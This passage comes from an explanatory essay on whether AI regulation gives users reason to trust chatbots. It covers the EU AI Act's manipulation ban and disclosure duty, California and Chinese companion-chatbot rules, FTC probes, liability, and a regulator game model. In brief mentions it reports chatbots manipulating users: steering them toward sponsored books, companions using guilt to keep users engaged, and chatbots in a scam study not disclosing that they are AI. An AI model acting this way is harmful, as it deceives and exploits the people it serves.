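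For now, the Act gives her little evidence of that kind. Its accuracy requirements apply to high-risk systems, and asking a general chatbot a medical question does not normally make it one. The start date for the high-risk rules has also moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the amended timetable in FEDIL's *AI Act update*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, attributes the postponement to delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The same amendment weakened companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI, so that they now have to take measures to support that understanding.

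### The ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the Act, which contains its outright bans, has applied since 2 February 2025. The ban on manipulation could matter a great deal for trust, because it concerns whose interests a system serves. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* sets out the conditions, drawing on guidance from the European Commission. All of them must hold:

- Somebody puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
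- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques have the aim or effect of seriously impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
- The resulting behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A plausible causal link must also connect the technique, the behaviour and the harm. Nobody has to have intended the manipulation, so the rule can be applied without settling whether a language model can intend anything. It also covers a chatbot that learned to manipulate people because training happened to reward it.

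The condition that harm be significant excludes much of the conduct that should worry users. In the study by Salvi and colleagues, chatbots that talked people into choosing sponsored books may well have distorted their decisions, but a reader who gets a slightly less suitable book has not suffered significant harm. Neither, probably, has someone who overpays for one packet of paracetamol. The Commission counts scale and cumulative effects, so a regulator could argue that millions of small losses add up to significant harm. EU law on unfair commercial practices also covers smaller harms.

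The ban also mostly excludes false answers that nobody planned. On the Commission's reading, a chatbot that misleads people by hallucinating, or producing invented or false output, does not break the ban if the provider has told users that this can happen. This makes sense because unintended errors aren't manipulation, which is what the ban targets. But it gives legal weight to a general warning, and such warnings do not reliably make users more careful. A notice under the chat box that the chatbot can make mistakes may therefore protect the company more than the woman.

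Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has also banned certain AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The amendment requires developers to have reasonable and adequate safeguards, judged partly against the state of the art. This requirement is closer to a test of trustworthiness than a warning is, because the developer has to change what the system does.

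### Telling people that it is a machine

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Among other things, it requires providers to design interactive AI systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), this duty is meant to help people make informed decisions, avoid over-reliance and calibrate their trust. The duty therefore has a goal for human trust, although *Beyond Trustworthy AI* criticizes the Act for promoting trustworthy AI without stating an explicit policy goal of that kind.

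The Commission reads the exception for obvious cases narrowly. There must be almost no doubt that the other party is a machine, and it isn't enough that most people have heard of chatbots. Software that only professional programmers can use may qualify, but a chatbot on a shop's help page does not. The notice has to appear by the first interaction. A sentence in the terms and conditions is not enough by itself, and neither is calling the system an "assistant".

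The European Commission thinks one prominent notice that a system is AI will usually be enough. It considers reminders likely to be necessary where people could more easily be misled or become attached, such as with health advice, financial advice and AI companions. It also warns of "banner blindness", in which people stop noticing a message they see all the time. A chatbot must also disclose that it is AI when someone asks. AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, should disclose that they are machines and whom they are acting for. The Commission's guidelines on the AI Act are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

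Knowing that an adviser is a machine can improve someone's judgement. Someone who had mistaken a chatbot for a pharmacist would have good reason to give its fluency less weight once she learned the truth. But the woman with the headache already knows she is using a chatbot, so she learns nothing new from Article 50's notice that she is interacting with AI. It would be more useful for her to know the chatbot's error rate on drug interactions, or whether a drug company has paid for a mention, but the notice covers neither.

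### What disclosure does to trust

Experiments show that disclosing the use of AI can have large effects on how people respond, though these don't always match the quality of what people are offered. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Xueming Luo and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to sales calls from a chatbot or from human workers. The chatbot sold as much as proficient workers when it did not disclose what it was, but purchases fell by almost 80% when it disclosed this at the start of the call. Customers who were told cut the conversation short and thought the chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

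The offer was the same with or without the disclosure, so customers learned nothing from the disclosure about whether the offer suited them. Their trust fell, but nothing suggests that it became more accurate. They may still have had a legitimate wish not to discuss their finances with a machine, and the law can protect that wish even if doing so doesn't affect how well they decide. The experiment took place before most people had used a capable chatbot, so the effect could be much smaller now.

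Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) found a similar drawback in *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency–Efficiency Tradeoff in Human–Machine Cooperation*. Their participants repeatedly played a game in which both players do well if they cooperate but each is tempted to cheat. Bots that people took for humans were better than real humans at getting their partners to cooperate. This advantage disappeared when people knew they were playing with a bot, and further rounds with a cooperative bot did not remove their bias against it.

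Disclosure can also lower people's stated trust in a chatbot without reducing its influence on them, as seems to have happened in one of Cheng and colleagues' advice experiments. If that is typical, a company could comply with Article 50 and its chatbot would mislead people about as often as it would without disclosure.

*The Transparency Dilemma* (Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments, with examples such as professors, analysts and investment funds. People who disclosed that they had used AI were also consistently trusted less than those who did not, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. They lost even more trust if somebody else exposed them. Whether disclosure preserves more trust than silence therefore depends on the chance of exposure. If a designer would lose 10 points of her clients' trust by disclosing and 20 by being exposed, she keeps more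 trust on average by staying quiet unless the chance of exposure is above 50%.

A compulsory disclosure rule with effective enforcement changes that calculation, and it also stops firms that disclose from losing customers to firms that don't. But it makes people more likely to believe that an account without a label is human. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 accounts that contact strangers online are run by AI, 60 of them honestly and 40 by scammers. If nobody discloses, an account has a 10% chance of being AI. If the 60 honest ones begin to disclose, only 40 of the remaining 940 are AI, or about 4%. An account without a label is then more likely to be human, but it is no safer, because the number of scam accounts has not changed.

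Gordon Pennycook and colleagues reported in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020) that when some false headlines carried warnings, people found the false headlines without warnings more believable.

### Companions in California and China

Telling people that a companion chatbot is a machine may do little for those who have always known this and become attached to it anyway. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law on companion chatbots in October 2025, and China's measures on them took effect on 15 July 2026, as Duball reports in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*. The table compares the California and Chinese rules with the parts of the EU's AI Act that apply to any interactive AI system.

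| | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI systems that interact directly with people | Chatbots that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Services that imitate a personality for continuing emotional interaction |
| Notice that it is AI | Required unless obvious | Required if a reasonable person would be misled, and for known minors | Required |
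| Reminders | Advised for companions and other risky uses | Every three hours for known minors | Every two hours of continuous use, at least for users who show signs of dependence |
| Emotional manipulation | Banned if significant harm is likely | No general ban | Banned if it leads users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests |
| Safety assessment before launch | Not for ordinary chatbots | Not required | Required |

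The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) is mainly about suicide and children. Operators may offer a companion chatbot only if they have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and they must publish the details. From July 2027, they must also report each year how often they have referred users to crisis services. These duties could make chatbots safer, and parents and researchers can check the published information.

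Earlier versions of the bill went further. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), which analyses the July text, describes a duty to take reasonable steps against strategies that manipulate users emotionally to keep them engaged, and reminders every three hours that were not limited to minors. A version analysed by the California State Assembly required audits with a free public summary. The signed law contains neither the duty nor the audits, both of which would have given users evidence about what a companion was doing to them. The bill's author, Senator Steve Padilla, has since proposed changes to the law in another bill, SB 300, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee has analysed.

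China's measures deal with manipulation more directly. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that providers must not flatter users excessively, encourage emotional dependence or damage their real relationships. When a user wants to leave, the service must stop promptly and not prolong the conversation. This would forbid the guilt-inducing replies that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps. Minors may not have virtual partners or virtual family members.

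Providers must assess a service's safety before launch and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check that the assessment has been done before they list the app. Providers assess themselves, but provincial officials review the reports every year and can inspect a provider that has failed to produce one.

These checks also serve the state. The same measures forbid content that violates "socialist core values" or endangers national honour, so an approved companion will not discuss some subjects freely. A Chinese user has some reason to trust it not to exploit her loneliness, but less reason to trust what it tells her about politics. Providers must also contact a guardian or emergency contact if they detect that a user is in mortal danger. This could save her life, but it requires the service to monitor what she writes.

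Xin Yanyan's *价值嵌入与程序防御* ("Value embedding and procedural defence", 2026) compares a draft of the Chinese measures with laws in California and New York. According to Xin, American laws aim to prevent suicide and self-harm but mostly let adults decide what relationships they want with AI, while China treats users as vulnerable and tries to shape the relationships themselves. The evidence on companion apps gives some support to China's approach, but that approach also requires trust in the officials who decide which relationships are healthy.

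Both laws leave out many systems that give factual advice. California's excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance, and China's excludes services that answer questions or help with work. Yet the flood-barrier experiment suggested that a chatbot may not need to be emotional to sway people.

### False claims and injuries

Laws against deception can make a company's own claims more informative. Any company can call its chatbot safe, so the word alone is almost no evidence that it is. If a false claim leads to a heavy penalty, a careless company risks more by making it than a careful one does, so the claim becomes a costly signal.

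The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has this power over unfair and deceptive practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

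The inquiry could produce evidence that users cannot get themselves, such as how a company's internal incident reports compare with its public statements. It has not established that either company broke the law. It could lead companies that fear punishment to publish precise figures and make sure they are true, or to use words like "helpful", which are too vague to prove false. The law would have to require precise figures to rule out the second response.

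Congress has not yet passed any of the three main bills on the most advanced AI systems. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards.

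Evaluators inside a company could see training methods and internal tests, which outsiders cannot. But an evaluation gives evidence only about what it tests. If the evaluators check whether the model helps people build weapons, their approval gives someone who asks the model about ibuprofen no more reason to believe its answer. That person might easily think it did if they heard only that the government had evaluated the model.

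The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The Philadelphia police, who received a false tip from a model they had not chosen to use, fit the term "third parties" better than the woman, who is a user. In the EU, a revised product liability directive treats software as a product, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring it into national law. The directive could help people injured by defective AI systems, but it is less clear whether a wrong sentence in a chatbot's answer counts as a product defect or as mere information, which the directive does not cover.

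Liability makes developers more careful only to the extent that injured people discover the cause and can prove it. Suppose a chatbot's errors do $10 million of harm a year, and the developer could prevent them by spending $4 million. If the developer had to pay for all the harm, it would spend the $4 million. If only one victim in five realises that the chatbot was to blame, the developer expects to pay $2 million and saves money by doing nothing. California's law partly deals with this by letting an injured person claim at least $1,000 per violation, however small the loss. A law could also require companies to keep records of what their chatbots told people, so that more victims could prove their case.

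### When should users trust a regulated developer?

Whether regulation gives users a reason to trust a developer depends on what the regulator does. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), by Zainab Alalawi and colleagues, models this with evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when people copy the most successful ones. In the model, users decide whether to trust AI systems, developers whether to make them safe, and regulators whether to do their job properly. A simpler game with invented numbers shows the main difficulty.

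Suppose a user gains 10 by relying on a careful developer's system, loses 40 by relying on a careless one's, and gets nothing if she relies on neither. If a share *q* of developers are careful, relying on a system she cannot check gives her an average of

10*q* − 40(1 − *q*)

This is positive only if *q* is greater than 0.8, so she should rely on the system if more than 80% of developers are careful.

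Being careful costs a developer 3, and an inspection that finds carelessness leads to a fine of 15. A developer who thinks only of money will be careful if

chance of inspection × 15 > 3

which means that the chance has to be above 20%. If the regulator could be counted on to inspect a quarter of all developers, every developer would be careful and users could safely trust them all.

But inspections also cost the regulator something. Suppose each one costs it 1, and that it gains 10, in praise or budget, whenever it catches somebody. Once all developers are careful, there is nobody left to catch, so it stops inspecting and some of them become careless again. The game is in equilibrium when 10% of developers are careless and the regulator inspects 20% of them. The user then gains 5 on average by trusting them. If each inspection cost the regulator 3, the equilibrium would have 30% of developers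 careless, and she would lose 5 on average:

| Cost of an inspection | Careless developers | User's average result from trusting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | +5 |
| 2 | 20% | 0 |
| 3 | 30% | −5 |

The developers face the same law and fine in all three rows, so someone who knew only that AI was regulated couldn't tell which row applied. A larger fine would not help in this game. If the fine doubled to 30, the regulator would need to inspect only 10% of developers, and the share who were careless would stay the same. The political scientist George Tsebelis made this point about crime in *Penalty Has No Impact on Crime* (1990). The result assumes that regulators care only about catching people, and real ones often have legal duties and professional pride. But it shows why regulators need to be rewarded for carrying out inspections as well as for finding violations.

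Alalawi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. In their model, safe AI and user trust developed only when regulators had an incentive to regulate well. Governments could create this incentive by rewarding good regulators, which worked if the AI was not too risky for users. Users could also create it by trusting AI only when its regulator was effective, provided that regulation didn't cost too much. To do this, users need to know how well the regulator is doing. Published inspection results would help, though most people would have to rely on journalists or consumer groups to read them.

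The EU's 2026 amendment strengthened the Commission's AI Office, which generally supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. These should include the leading chatbots. The office can demand information, inspect offices and impose fines. For banned practices, the Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Even a 1% chance of a €700 million fine would justify spending up to €7 million on compliance. Under China's companion measures, the highest fine is about $30,000, so the fine alone could not justify spending more than that, even if detection were certain. Chinese regulators can also order a company to stop providing the service, a much more serious threat.

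### Labels, delays and fraud

A label certifying that a system complies with the law can raise trust in the system more than the law has raised its trustworthiness. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (Benjamin Edelman, 2011) reports an extreme case, in which websites with a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as websites without one. Disreputable sites had more to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe's standards were too weak to keep them out. A stricter scheme run by the Better Business Bureau did not have this problem.

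The AI Act could also encourage trust that isn't warranted. High-risk systems will need a CE mark, the label already found on toys and electrical goods sold in Europe, and for many uses the provider may assess the system itself. Amugongo and colleagues also warn of "ethics washing", in which an organisation adopts a framework of principles to look ethical without changing what it does. The Act does say that complying with Article 50's transparency rules is not evidence that a system is otherwise lawful, and the European Commission repeats this in its guidelines. But few users will read the guidelines, and a chatbot that opens with an official-looking notice may seem to have passed a test.

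Law is also slow. The Commission published its guidelines on Article 50 only 13 days before the duty began to apply. The ban on systems that make sexual images of people without consent came after such apps had spread. A company can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight, while the standards for testing high-risk systems have been more than a year late. Broad duties stay useful longer than detailed ones. The duty not to deceive consumers, for example, covers chatbots even though nobody had them in mind when Congress gave the FTC its powers. But a company may not know what a broad duty requires until a regulator or court decides its case.

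Criminals such as the romance scammers will ignore all these rules, but the companies whose models they use may not be able to. Article 50 places the disclosure duty on whoever provides the finished system, and the Commission wants that system to disclose that it is AI when asked, which the models in the scam study never did. If a scammer uses a company's own chatbot, the duty falls on the company. But a scammer who builds his own program on the company's model may become the provider, and the duty does not explicitly apply to the underlying model. The Commission only encourages developers to build disclosure into their models. Making this compulsory would cover scammers who rent a model from a law-abiding company, but not those who download one and change it.

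Schneier's proposal to put legal duties on the companies that control AI systems has the same limit, but it fits the woman's situation well because she is dealing with an identifiable company that has an office and a great deal to lose, rather than with a criminal. The company already knows, or could find out, how often its chatbot is wrong about warfarin. A law could require it to measure that rate, let an inspector check the figure, and show her the figure next to the chatbot's answer.
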